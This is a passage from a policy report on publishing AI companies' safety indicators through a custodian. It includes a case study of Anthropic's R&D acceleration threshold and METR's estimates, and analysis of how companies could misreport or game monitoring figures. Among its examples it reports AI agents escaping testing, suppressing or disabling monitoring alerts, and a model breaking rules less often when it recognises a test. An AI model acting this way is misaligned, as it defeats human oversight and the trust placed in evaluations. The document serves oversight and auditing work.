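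One company's consent can make a total publishable. In the unsafe example with values of 60, 30 and 10, suppose the largest company waives its protection. The custodian then has to protect only the other two, and sdcTools adjusts the rule accordingly. The remaining 10 must be at least 20% of 30, which is 6, so the total is safe. The largest company can still estimate the second one's value, but its estimate would be 40, a third too high. A waiver from the second company alone would not make the total safe, because the largest would still need protection.

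Companies should consent to publication when they make the commitment, for a fixed number of years and before anyone knows the figures. If they were asked each quarter, they would refuse whenever the figures were bad. A commitment to monitor AI agents could include a sentence allowing the custodian to publish the company's coverage every quarter until 2030. Companies that list their shares routinely accept a similar obligation to publish their accounts, whether or not the year was good.

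Some companies will refuse to publish, and it matters how readers interpret that. Economists have argued that companies tend not to stay silent, because those with better figures than the silent group's average gain by publishing. If five companies have coverage of 99%, 95%, 90%, 80% and 60%, and readers assume that any silent company is average among the silent ones, the company with 99% will publish to stand out. The other four average about 81%, so those with 95% and 90% publish too. The remaining two average 70%, so the one with 80% publishes, and readers can then infer that the last company has the worst figure.

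This process often stalls because a silent company can plausibly claim security reasons. A custodian that had seen the figure could say whether those reasons were genuine, which would make the excuse much less effective. For this to work, companies would have to give the custodian their data even if they refused to let it be published.

Companies would not have to consent to much for most of the five indicators in the first set proposed earlier. The table adds the compute share as an example of a figure that needs more protection.

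| Figure | Published for each company in the next quarterly release | Held back |
|---|---|---|
| Required tests finished on time | Exact count | Test content that would help an attacker |
| Time given to outside testers | Average and shortest number of days | Nothing |
| Late security fixes | Exact percentage | Which flaws are still open |
| Monitoring coverage | Exact percentage | Which systems lack monitoring, for up to 90 days |
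| Incidents | Count by severity, with the overall detection rate | Detection rates for each type of violation |
| Safety's share of compute | Pass or fail, if the company promised a level | Exact share, for one year |

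## A test case: how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

Anthropic's threshold for how much AI speeds up the company's research is one of the few safety commitments that include a number. Between August and November 2026, Anthropic and METR gave at least five estimates of how close the company was to that number. During those months, Anthropic first denied that it had reached the threshold and later said that it had crossed it.

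### What the threshold triggers

The threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy is two years of progress, at the average rate from 2018 to 2024, in a single year. Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode, that by the time the company reaches this threshold, it plans to have security strong enough to stop the world's best-resourced hackers from stealing its models and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development.

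The figure matters because it determines when Anthropic's safeguards are due. A high figure is not a breach, since Anthropic did not promise to stay below the threshold. The safeguards should have been ready in July 2026 if the company reached the threshold that month, or in November if it reached the threshold then.

The definition leaves room for dispute about that date. Anthropic was founded in 2021, so an average rate for 2018 to 2024 has to describe the whole field, whereas the best data on Anthropic's current speed come from its own models. It is also unclear whether AI has to cause the speedup. Rodriguez describes the threshold as the point at which Anthropic's AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. On that reading, a speedup from hiring or a new source of data would not count, though it would if only the rate matters.

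### Anthropic's own figures

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, and cited a staff survey on how people used the model. In a May review, METR (2026) accepted the conclusion but not the evidence. It objected that the survey had too small a sample and too few answer options, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it fully.

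In September Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. It grades AI's part in the company's research from AL0 (no role) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervise. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and had not reached full autonomy in any area Anthropic measured.

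Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. A custodian would want people to re-rate a sample of the work, and would have to treat a change of rating model as a possible break in the series, since a new model might give the same work higher ratings.

The index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done, so even perfect ratings would not show whether Anthropic had reached its threshold. If the 26% of the work that Claude leads took no time and the rest took as long as before, the work overall would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Doubling the speed would also require AI to speed up much of the work that people still lead.

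The same publication contains several figures similar to the indicators proposed earlier. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and an online monitor checked all their actions before execution. It blocked roughly one decision in 47,000, or over 21,000 of the more than a billion decisions made that month, but without a detection rate nobody can say how many bad decisions it missed. During one week in July, safety work received about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development, an estimate the company calls conservative. Business Today reports that the company wants other developers to publish similar measurements regularly, and that it admits there is no standard method.

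Anthropic's August risk report stated that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2" and that the company's models had not reached the threshold. Rodriguez reports that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers. The public statement was accurate, but readers could not tell from it whether the speedup was 1.97 or a much lower figure, such as 1.2.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but differs on the threshold. METR calls it an early warning threshold and thinks those models had plausibly already crossed it. METR also said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to ETV Bharat.

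Two system cards gave further estimates in the autumn. The Claude Opus 5.5 card gave the figure already mentioned, 1.5 times or more, and the Claude Haiku 5.5 card gave about 1.7 times. Since 1.5 was a minimum, the speedup may not have changed between the two.

### METR's estimate

METR worked on its assessment from 12 August to 29 October. It received benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training methods and compute, headcounts, internal surveys, and figures on Anthropic's code output and its spending on running AI agents. It also interviewed about 15 employees on a wide range of subjects, excluding particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive, according to the passages thezvi quotes. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal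 systems or unreleased models.

The main public result uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how fast that number rose before and after October 2025:

*Acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 ÷ points gained per year before*

METR estimates an acceleration of 1.9 for Anthropic's models, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. As a hypothetical example, the acceleration would be 1.9 if the models had been gaining 10 points a year and then gained 19.

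METR's overall judgment is slightly different. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This range is wider than the confidence interval because it also includes uncertainty that the benchmark scores cannot resolve, and the team disagreed about how to weigh the evidence.

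METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speedup, and that other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. One reason is that the acceleration began around when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. Rodriguez adds that a hiring spree or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted.

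The staff polls gave much larger numbers. In informal Slack polls, employees using the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company to the same degree. For example, an engineer who writes code 12 times as fast may still wait just as long for a training run to finish.

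METR says its estimate may be too high because AECI covers tasks that are easy to check, or because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. It says the estimate may also be too low because some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and because AECI has sometimes understated growth in models' practical abilities.

METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress within 12 months. It has little confidence in this because its view changed several times as it received more detailed information.

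### How the choices move the verdict

METR's figure was 1.9, compared with 1.7 in the Haiku card, mainly because METR included new models that Anthropic had not released. Anthropic had finished training three of them between July and October. thezvi notes that, with only the public models, one could argue that Claude Mythos was a single large step and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. A company's threshold for its own research should account for its unreleased models, since those are the ones its researchers use.

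The philosopher Toby Ord makes a related objection to the figure that includes them. Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, he gets an acceleration of about 1.4.

The choice of baseline matters just as much. If Anthropic's early progress in the example above was unusually slow, and a normal pace would have been 12 points a year instead of 10, the same 19 points would give an acceleration of about 1.6. When METR included other companies' models, its estimate fell to 1.4, according to Lorica. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, or may have tuned its models less closely to the tests than its rivals had.

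This lower figure deserves more attention than it has had, because the threshold's own baseline has to describe the field. But it is not conclusive either, because METR's baseline covers a later period than the policy's, which runs from 2018 to 2024. METR's estimates are too low for the threshold if the field moved faster in that later period than it did on average from 2018 to 2024, and too high if it moved more slowly.

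Finally, AI may cause only part of the total speedup. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made it 1.8 times as fast. For AI alone to double the pace, the total speedup would have to be 2.25 times. This calculation adds the effects of the different causes. If the effects multiply instead, AI's part of a doubling is a factor of about 1.74.

| Choice | Acceleration | Against a threshold of 2 |
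|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 card, without the newest unreleased models | About 1.7 | Below |
| METR's AECI estimate, with them | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | Just below, but the interval includes 2 |
| The same, with other companies' models | 1.4 | Below |
| Ord's allowance for the Mythos training run | About 1.4 | Below |
| Lowest and highest of METR's benchmark analyses | 1.1 and 2.9 | Either side |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 (1.3 to 3) | At the threshold |
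| AI's part of that judgment, if causes add up | About 1.8 | Below |

METR considers the case for a crossing stronger than the table suggests. Most of METR's variations on the benchmark analysis came out near 2, according to Rodriguez, and the extremes are outliers. METR also had evidence beyond the benchmarks, which strengthened its belief in the doubling. But on the public evidence, Anthropic was near the threshold and might have been on either side of it.

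Someone therefore has to decide how to treat an estimate whose range includes the threshold. With a central estimate of 1.9, Anthropic had not crossed the threshold if the central estimate must reach 2, but had comfortably crossed it if the interval only has to include 2. The second rule seems better for a threshold meant to give early warning, because strengthening security a few months too soon does much less harm than doing so a few months too late.

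Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since stated, in its latest filing for its stock-market listing, that it had crossed the threshold, citing both the current pace and what it expects from its next models. The company said only that it was evaluating the implications. Including expected models is sensible for an early warning, but it is another difference from the August statement. Readers cannot tell how much of the change since August came from faster research and how much from a different way of judging it. The follow-up report that Anthropic promised in early November would be the natural place to explain this, but the company does not appear to have published it yet.

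### What the redactions removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public. METR kept the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether findings depended heavily on the redacted material. METR could state its broadest conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

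The public version contains the AECI estimate and its interval, a summary of the data METR saw, and some of what employees said. Anthropic removed the detailed description of those data, the analysis of bottlenecks, and most of the reasoning behind the 80%. The redactions also limited METR's ability to give more detailed estimates of the acceleration, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

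Anthropic's concern about helping its rivals is a reason to hide which techniques produced the speedup, but not the speedup itself, which the company let METR publish. The redactions therefore mainly obscured what caused the speedup. METR acknowledges that outsiders cannot weigh the evidence themselves and must rely on its judgment more than it considers ideal.

The argument over Ord's estimate shows how this limits debate. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR had based its conclusion mainly on evidence that Anthropic redacted, and that the benchmark scores were only the part left unredacted. He may well be right, but Ord cannot check the redacted evidence. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, tested the result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced by what he found. His check is useful support for the benchmark trend, although public data cannot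 show what caused it.

Other specialists also changed their minds. Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, said he had been seriously wrong. Such reactions show that well-informed people trust METR, but they add little independent evidence.

thezvi would have preferred fewer redactions, though he accepts them if they were the price of getting the report at all. He also backs a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version. A less drastic step would be to let a second evaluator read all 100 pages in confidence and say publicly whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions. Rivals would learn nothing from this, and the public would no longer depend on one organization's reading.

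### What a regular series would have settled

A fixed definition could have prevented most of the confusion over 1.5, 1.7, 1.9 and 2. It would have to specify the index, the baseline years, whose models count, whether AI must be the cause, and what happens when the interval includes the threshold. Anthropic could have settled all of this when it wrote the policy, before anyone knew which choices would put it over the threshold. It would then have had to report 1.97 in August instead of "less than a factor of 2".

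A second release date would help to test Ord's objection. Suppose the 19 points gained in the past year were 14 points of steady growth and a one-off jump of 5. The index would then gain 3.5 points in the next quarter, compared with 4.75 if all 19 were steady growth. One new model's score could easily hide this 1.25-point difference, so a single further release might not be enough. After a year the difference would be 5 points, which should be much easier to see.

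A revision rule would have dealt with the unreleased models. A custodian might assign each model to the quarter its training ended, and revise that quarter's figure after getting the model's scores. Readers would then have seen the figure change from 1.7 to 1.9, with the added models listed beside it.

Applying the same rules to other developers would show whether Anthropic is unusual. OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" toward an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express, but readers cannot compare a target date with a rate of acceleration.

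None of this would establish how much of the speedup AI caused, because there is no record of how fast Anthropic would have moved without it. The company could estimate this better by withholding its best models from randomly chosen teams for a few weeks, but it would lose research time. A series built on AECI would also provide little information about work that is hard to grade, however often the custodian published it.

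Even an undisputed figure would establish only when Anthropic crossed the threshold. Checking whether it had kept its commitment to have security and monitoring in place on that date would take separate figures on both.

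## Misreporting and gaming by the companies measured

Almost every indicator proposed so far would be based on records kept by the company it describes. Company A, the imaginary developer in the specimen release, runs both the scheduler that lists its agents' runs and the monitor that reads them, and it could lose customers if its coverage fell. It might respond by monitoring more runs, but it might also raise the figure without monitoring any better, sometimes without lying.

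### Six ways to report 95%

Suppose that Company A made 10 million tool-using runs in a quarter and monitored 8 million of them, so its true coverage was 80%. It could still report about 95% in any of these ways:

| Method | What Company A does | Millions of runs | False statement? | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False entries | Marks 1.5 million unmonitored runs as monitored | 9.5 ÷ 10 | Yes | Random checks of records |
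| Omitted records | Deletes 1.6 million unmonitored runs from its list | 8 ÷ 8.4 | Yes | A list that the company does not control |
| Convenient definition | Counts 1.5 million runs that the monitor could have read but did not | 9.5 ÷ 10 | Not if it discloses the definition | A definition written by the custodian |
| Not looking | Never searches for a forgotten cluster that made 1.6 million runs | 8 ÷ 8.4 | Not knowingly | An outside list, and a duty to search |
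| Shifting activity | Pays a contractor to make 1.6 million runs that the definition excludes | 8 ÷ 8.4 | No | Figures on work moved elsewhere |
| Hollow improvement | Adds a cheap monitor that catches very little to 1.5 million runs | 9.5 ÷ 10 | No | The detection rate |

A company that never looks for unlisted machines leaves the same records as one that deliberately omits them, and a custodian can seldom establish what the staff knew. The custodian should therefore require each company to search for unlisted machines every quarter and to state how it searched, so that skipping the search breaks a rule regardless of what the company knew.

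False entries can also be honest mistakes. Brundage and colleagues note that financial auditors distinguish sharply between error and fraud. The direction of the mistakes can help tell the two apart. If honest mistakes are equally likely to help or hurt the company, 18 or more out of 20 would help it only about once in 5,000 times. This test doesn't work for missing runs, because a forgotten cluster is usually unmonitored too, so leaving it out tends to raise reported coverage even when the omission is innocent.

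On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The complaint does not specify whether OpenAI ignored the signs or missed them, which are very different accusations. It also alleges that OpenAI refused to give the state detailed information on all the incidents it knew of.

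OpenAI says it has published detailed technical and independent reports and engaged constructively with the state, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims. A published coverage rate would have greatly narrowed this part of the dispute, since a percentage is easier to check than an assurance of oversight.

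### When the indicator becomes the goal

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical relationship tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its popular wording, that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Campbell's law, from the social psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that the more heavily decisions depend on a number, the more pressure people feel to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the work it was meant to track. One of his examples was schools that teach to the test.

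Goodhart's law explains why the metric in the table improves when safety does not. Before anyone publishes coverage, the companies with high coverage may well be the careful ones, which would make it a fair guide to safety. Once customers reward high coverage, every company has a reason to extend its monitoring as cheaply as possible. Suppose Company A monitors 80% of its runs and catches 80% of the violations in those runs, or 64% of all violations. If it switches to a cheaper monitor that covers 95% of runs but catches only half of the violations in them, coverage rises by 15 points while overall detection falls to 47.5%.

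Strathern's version of Goodhart's law is too strong. In the Gujarat experiment, pollution readings were the target and pollution still fell, because the new rules made honest readings more likely. A measure fails as a target mainly when it is easier to change the number than the thing it represents. Before adopting an indicator, a custodian should ask engineers for the easiest way to improve the number, then change the definition or add a second figure that would reveal such gaming.

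### Libor, Doing Business and China's air monitors

Libor, the London Interbank Offered Rate, once determined the interest on loans and derivatives worth hundreds of trillions of dollars. Each morning a panel of large banks estimated what it would cost them to borrow from one another. The banks also held contracts whose value depended on the resulting rate. In June 2012 Barclays agreed to pay British and American authorities about $450 million. Its traders had asked colleagues to shift submissions to benefit their trading positions, and during the financial crisis the bank had submitted low rates to avoid looking weak.

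As a safeguard, the organizers dropped the four highest and four lowest submissions from the panel of 16 banks and averaged the other eight. A single bank could still lower the average. Suppose its honest answer was 3.00%, among the middle eight, and the highest of the four discarded low answers was 2.92%. If the bank submitted 2.80% instead, that answer would be discarded, and 2.92% would replace 3.00% in the middle eight. The average would fall by 0.08 ÷ 8, or 0.01 percentage points, which is worth $250,000 over three months on a $10 billion contract.

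It can also be hard to prove that someone's judgment was dishonest. In July 2025 the UK Supreme Court quashed the conviction of Tom Hayes, a trader jailed over Libor, because the judge had not properly left it to the jury to decide whether the submissions were genuine. Regulators have replaced Libor, and the main dollar rate now comes from actual overnight loans, typically more than $1 trillion a day. A custodian should likewise prefer logs to opinions. When it needs an opinion, such as on how severe an incident was, it should get one from someone other than the company.

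The publisher can also come under pressure. The World Bank's Doing Business index ranked 190 economies by how easy it was to run a business there. In 2021 an outside investigation by the law firm WilmerHale found that staff, under pressure from senior leaders, had altered China's data for the 2018 edition, which raised its rank from 85th to 78th. At the time, the bank wanted its member countries, including China, to agree to a capital increase. Kristalina Georgieva, one of the leaders named, was by 2021 the head of the International Monetary Fund. She disputed the findings and kept her job. The bank discontinued the index. A publisher should therefore log every late change and who asked for it, and let an outsider recompute the results, even when the companies report their data honestly.

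The best statistical evidence of misreporting comes from Chinese cities, where local officials used to report air pollution themselves. The central government later automated the monitors, switching cities over on different days. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compares readings just before and just after each city's switch, a method called regression discontinuity design. There was no reason for actual pollution to jump on that day, so a sudden change in the readings points to a change in reporting.

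Across 654 such comparisons, reported levels of PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometers across) rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. If the automatic readings were correct, the earlier reports had left out about 26% of the pollution (1 − 1 ÷ 1.35). Greenstone and colleagues found that under-reporting was greater in poorer cities and in those with more actual pollution. Officials' incentives explain this pattern more easily than the change of instruments does, although new equipment might also read somewhat higher than old equipment.

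ABFER's *Strategic Capture Of Monitors*, a set of slides discussing a newer study, describes signs of manipulation from before monitoring was automated. Cities then reported their number of "Blue Sky Days", and researchers found readings bunched at the cutoff for such a day. A custodian could run the same test on its own data. If a company must fix serious flaws within 30 days and an implausible number of fixes are dated day 29 or 30, someone should inspect those dates. The slides also describe evidence that collusive ties with monitors later formed through procurement and led to under-reporting. Automation therefore moves the opportunity to cheat from the people who write down readings to the people who supply and run the equipment. In an AI company, those would be the engineers who decide which machines send their logs to the custodian.

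### Tests that the subject can recognize

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests for years because their engine software detected when they were being tested. Laboratories used a fixed driving cycle, which the software identified from signals such as the movement of the steering wheel, which hardly turns in a laboratory. The software ran the emissions controls fully during tests and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of September 2015. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

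The laboratory readings had been accurate, and more of them would not have exposed the cheating. Researchers at West Virginia University raised suspicion when they drove some of the cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment. The European Union has since added road tests to its approval process.

An AI model can behave differently in tests even if no one programmed it to. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that a new kind of training had cut covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% of test runs to 0.4%. But the trained model also reasoned more often that it might be in a test, and recognizing a test made it less likely to break the rules. Part of the improvement may therefore not carry over to real use.

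The problem appears to be growing. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a statement quoted by NPR that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in settings where they believe nobody is watching. But Alex Mallen of Redwood Research sees fairly strong evidence that current systems do not game their tasks to pursue any very long-term goal.

Both may be right. A model without hidden long-term plans can still follow the rules more carefully when it recognizes a test, which would make its measured violation rate too low. Recognizing a test could also distort a detection rate based on staged violations. The rate would be too high if the model hid its behavior less carefully than in real work, and too low if it hid it more carefully. A custodian could reduce the problem by building staged violations from past real runs and having people review a random sample of actual work. If a model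 broke a rule in 0.4% of tests but in 2% of the sampled runs, the custodian should publish both figures.

### How many records to check

To look for false entries, the custodian can pick records at random and compare each with the underlying evidence, such as the monitor's raw output. If a share *q* of the records is false, each check has a chance of 1 − *q* of hitting a sound one. The chance that all *n* checks hit sound records is (1 − *q*)^*n*, so:

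*Chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − q)^n*

If 2% of the records are false, 150 checks will find at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.98^150, or about 95%.

| Share of records that are false | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 2% | 149 | 228 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The total number of records hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of it, so 150 checks work about as well on 10 million runs as on 100,000. This makes false entries a poor way to inflate a coverage rate. To raise its rate from 80% to 95%, Company A would have to falsify 15% of its records, and 20 checks would then have a 96% chance of finding at least one false entry.

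Random checks are much weaker protection when a few records matter a great deal. If 150 checks find nothing, the custodian can be fairly confident that fewer than 2% of the records are false, but in a set of 10 million that could still mean almost 200,000 false records. One of them could describe a serious break-in that the company labeled as routine. Serious incidents therefore need a complete review, while a sample is enough for ordinary runs.

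The formula also assumes that the checker recognizes every false record. If forgeries fool the checker half the time, the effective share of false records falls from 2% to 1%, and 150 checks have a 78% chance of catching at least one. The custodian should draw the sample only after the company has submitted its data, so that the company can't know in advance which records will be checked.

How the custodian samples the logs also matters. Suppose the company falsified its logs on two days of a 90-day quarter. A custodian who picked five days at random and read every record from them might read half a million records, but would have only an 11% chance of including either of the bad days. Reading the same number of records drawn at random from the whole quarter would almost certainly turn up false ones.

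### Finding records that the company never made

Sampling from Company A's log would not reveal the 450,000 runs missing from its specimen release, because every logged run could be genuine even if the log is incomplete. The checker can find missing records only by starting from a different list and looking for each item in the company's log.

Three kinds of list could serve:

- **Billing.** A cloud provider's invoice gives the computing time it sold. For data centers that a developer owns, the electricity bill is a cruder substitute, but it also comes from an outside company.
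- **Access logs.** An agent usually needs credentials to open files or reach other systems. If the access system issued credentials to a run that the scheduler does not list, the run is missing.
- **Chip use.** AI chips record how busy they are. Heavy use at a time when the scheduler shows no jobs would need an explanation.

Suppose the cloud bill shows 9.0 million chip-hours and the scheduler accounts for 8.6 million. The other 400,000, or 4.4%, may be idle time, maintenance or unlisted runs. The custodian can't tell which from the bill alone, but it knows how many chip-hours the company has to explain. It could publish the unexplained share next to the coverage rate to show readers how incomplete the log might be.

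Some records are more independent of the company than others. The company's staff usually run its access system and can alter chip records, though they would have to make consistent changes in several places. Bills are harder to alter but cannot show what a chip was doing. Chan and colleagues point out that AI systems' work is easier to audit than human work because the systems generate extensive logs and other intermediate output.

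Comparing two incomplete lists can help estimate how many incidents are missing from both, a method ecologists use to count animals. If the company's tracker contains 40 incidents and outsiders reported 12, of which 6 are also in the tracker, then the tracker seems to contain about half of all incidents, and the total is probably around 80 (40 × 12 ÷ 6). The method assumes that incidents on one list are no more likely than the rest to be on the second. Conspicuous incidents are likely to be on both, so the true total is probably higher.

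### Tamper-evident logs and rotating checks

A company might record an event correctly, then alter the entry after seeing the quarter's figures. A tamper-evident log makes such changes visible. Each new entry includes a short code computed from the previous entry, so changing an old entry breaks the match with the next one. The company could hide the change by recomputing every later code, so it should send the latest code to the custodian every day. If it then changed any entry made up to that point, the recomputed code would not match the custodian's copy. The code reveals nothing about the log's contents.

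Tamper-evident logs do not prevent false data from being entered in the first place. They also work only if the system that writes them keeps running, and a company's own AI agents may be able to interfere with it. According to the Associated Press, California says OpenAI disclosed in early October that internally deployed agents were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A company whose agents had corrupted its records could report a false figure in good faith. The logging system should therefore run on machines that agents cannot access and send the custodian a signal every few minutes so that the custodian can detect any interruption.

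Rotating indicators makes it harder for companies to prepare for a particular measurement. A custodian could publish a list of 20 additional figures and collect 3 of them each quarter, chosen at random after the quarter ends. Each figure would have a 15% chance of selection in any quarter and a 48% chance of being selected at least once in a year. Companies would have to maintain all 20, but the custodian would pay to collect only 3 each quarter.

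Rotating the figures would leave gaps in their series. A custodian should therefore keep its main indicators fixed and rotate only the additional figures and the checks on the main ones, such as which outside list it compares with the company's log.

### When a penalty deters

A company that weighs costs against benefits will report honestly if

*chance of detection × penalty > gain from misreporting*

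Here, a false record counts as detected only if it is also proved and punished. Suppose a custodian has a 95% chance of finding a false record, the state then has a 50% chance of suing, and it wins 50% of its cases. The company would pay in about 24% of cases, so a $1 million penalty would have an expected cost of about $240,000.

California's SB 53 is the most direct legal basis for such a penalty. It prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it, according to a summary by the law firm ZwillGen. It also prohibits large developers from misleading the public about whether they comply with their own safety frameworks. "Misleading" might cover some definitions chosen to favor the company, as well as outright lies.

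The law might not cover every published indicator. If a company's framework promises to monitor all tool-using runs, a false coverage rate is a false statement about compliance with the framework. But if the framework never mentions monitoring, the state would have to argue that the rate concerns how the company manages catastrophic risk. Companies could remove this doubt by writing the indicators into their frameworks.

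Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* bases the penalty on the severity of the violation, caps it at $1 million per violation, and allows only the Attorney General to sue for it. The section applies only to large developers and does not specify whether four false quarterly figures count as one violation or four.

Lawmakers weakened the rule before passing it. A September 2025 committee analysis for the California Assembly lists amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. The exemption is sensible, because companies would otherwise hesitate to publish any figure that might need revision. But it probably would not protect a company that never looked for unlisted runs, since a figure nobody tried to check is hard to call reasonable.

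The $1 million cap on penalties is a bigger problem. If a false coverage rate helps a developer win a contract worth $20 million in profit, the maximum penalty will not deter it, even if it is certain to be caught. One million dollars is 0.2% of $500 million, the revenue above which New York's law treats a developer as large. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it in August 2026, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

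The caption of California's complaint against OpenAI cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves, along with any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, 400 times as much.

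Recovering the profits could matter far more. If a company that is caught has to give up its gain as well as pay a penalty, misreporting stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection, multiplied by the gain plus the penalty, exceeds the gain. With a 95% chance of detection overall and a $1 million penalty, misreporting isn't worthwhile for any gain below $19 million, compared with $950,000 for the penalty alone. But a court would have to work out how much of a company's profit came from one false figure, which would usually be difficult.

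Losing the trust of customers and investors may cost a company more than the penalties under either law. That risk deters misreporting only if people hear about false figures, so the custodian should have the right to announce them without waiting for the Attorney General to sue.

### Whistleblowers

An employee who knows about a forgotten cluster can tell the custodian more than the custodian would learn from thousands of random checks. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025), SB 53 prohibits retaliation against employees who report safety concerns or violations, and requires large developers to tell employees about their rights, set up anonymous reporting and update whistleblowers regularly.

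According to the summary *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, the protection covers employees who report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or certain other employees. That list does not include a nonprofit custodian, so an engineer who went straight to one would be taking a risk. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October disputed what they had been free to tell outside organizations, and it is unclear whether this law would have settled the dispute.

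The amendments that lowered the penalty also removed contractors from the protection, even though a company could give contractors the work it has shifted outside a definition. Employees who win a case can get only court orders and their legal fees, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier* (2025). An engineer who risks a well-paid job would therefore get no damages for harm to their career.

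As proposed earlier, each company would sign a list of what its staff may tell the custodian. Until the law changes, that list should cover contractors too. The custodian should treat a tip as a reason to inspect particular records, not as a finding, because an employee may be mistaken or have a grievance.

### Whether measurement drives problems out of sight

If every incident a company counts makes it look worse, its staff have a reason to count fewer. They may discuss a near-miss by phone instead of filing a report, or leave a strange alert uninvestigated. The lawsuit against OpenAI shows why a company might fear counting. OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and the state put that number in the opening pages of its complaint. A company spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out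 OpenAI for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. A rival that searched less carefully and found only five cases would have had fewer to disclose.

This is a serious objection, but companies already keep much out of view. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that OpenAI and other companies often disclosed agents' breakouts weeks or months later, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. California passed SB 53 partly to get more evidence about AI risks, but *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, still lists getting enough information on serious incidents to the government among the things the state needs to do.

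The rules can also change the cost of reporting honestly. A company will report an incident if doing so costs less than the expected penalty for hiding it, which is the penalty times the chance of being caught. Suppose reporting costs $2 million in lost business and a hidden incident has a 25% chance of coming to light. The penalty for hiding it would have to exceed $8 million, eight times California's cap. If reporting cost only $200,000, a penalty just over $800,000 would be enough. The custodian can lower the cost of reporting by publishing each count with its detection rate. Regulators can lower it further by punishing concealment much more severely than incidents that a company reports on time.

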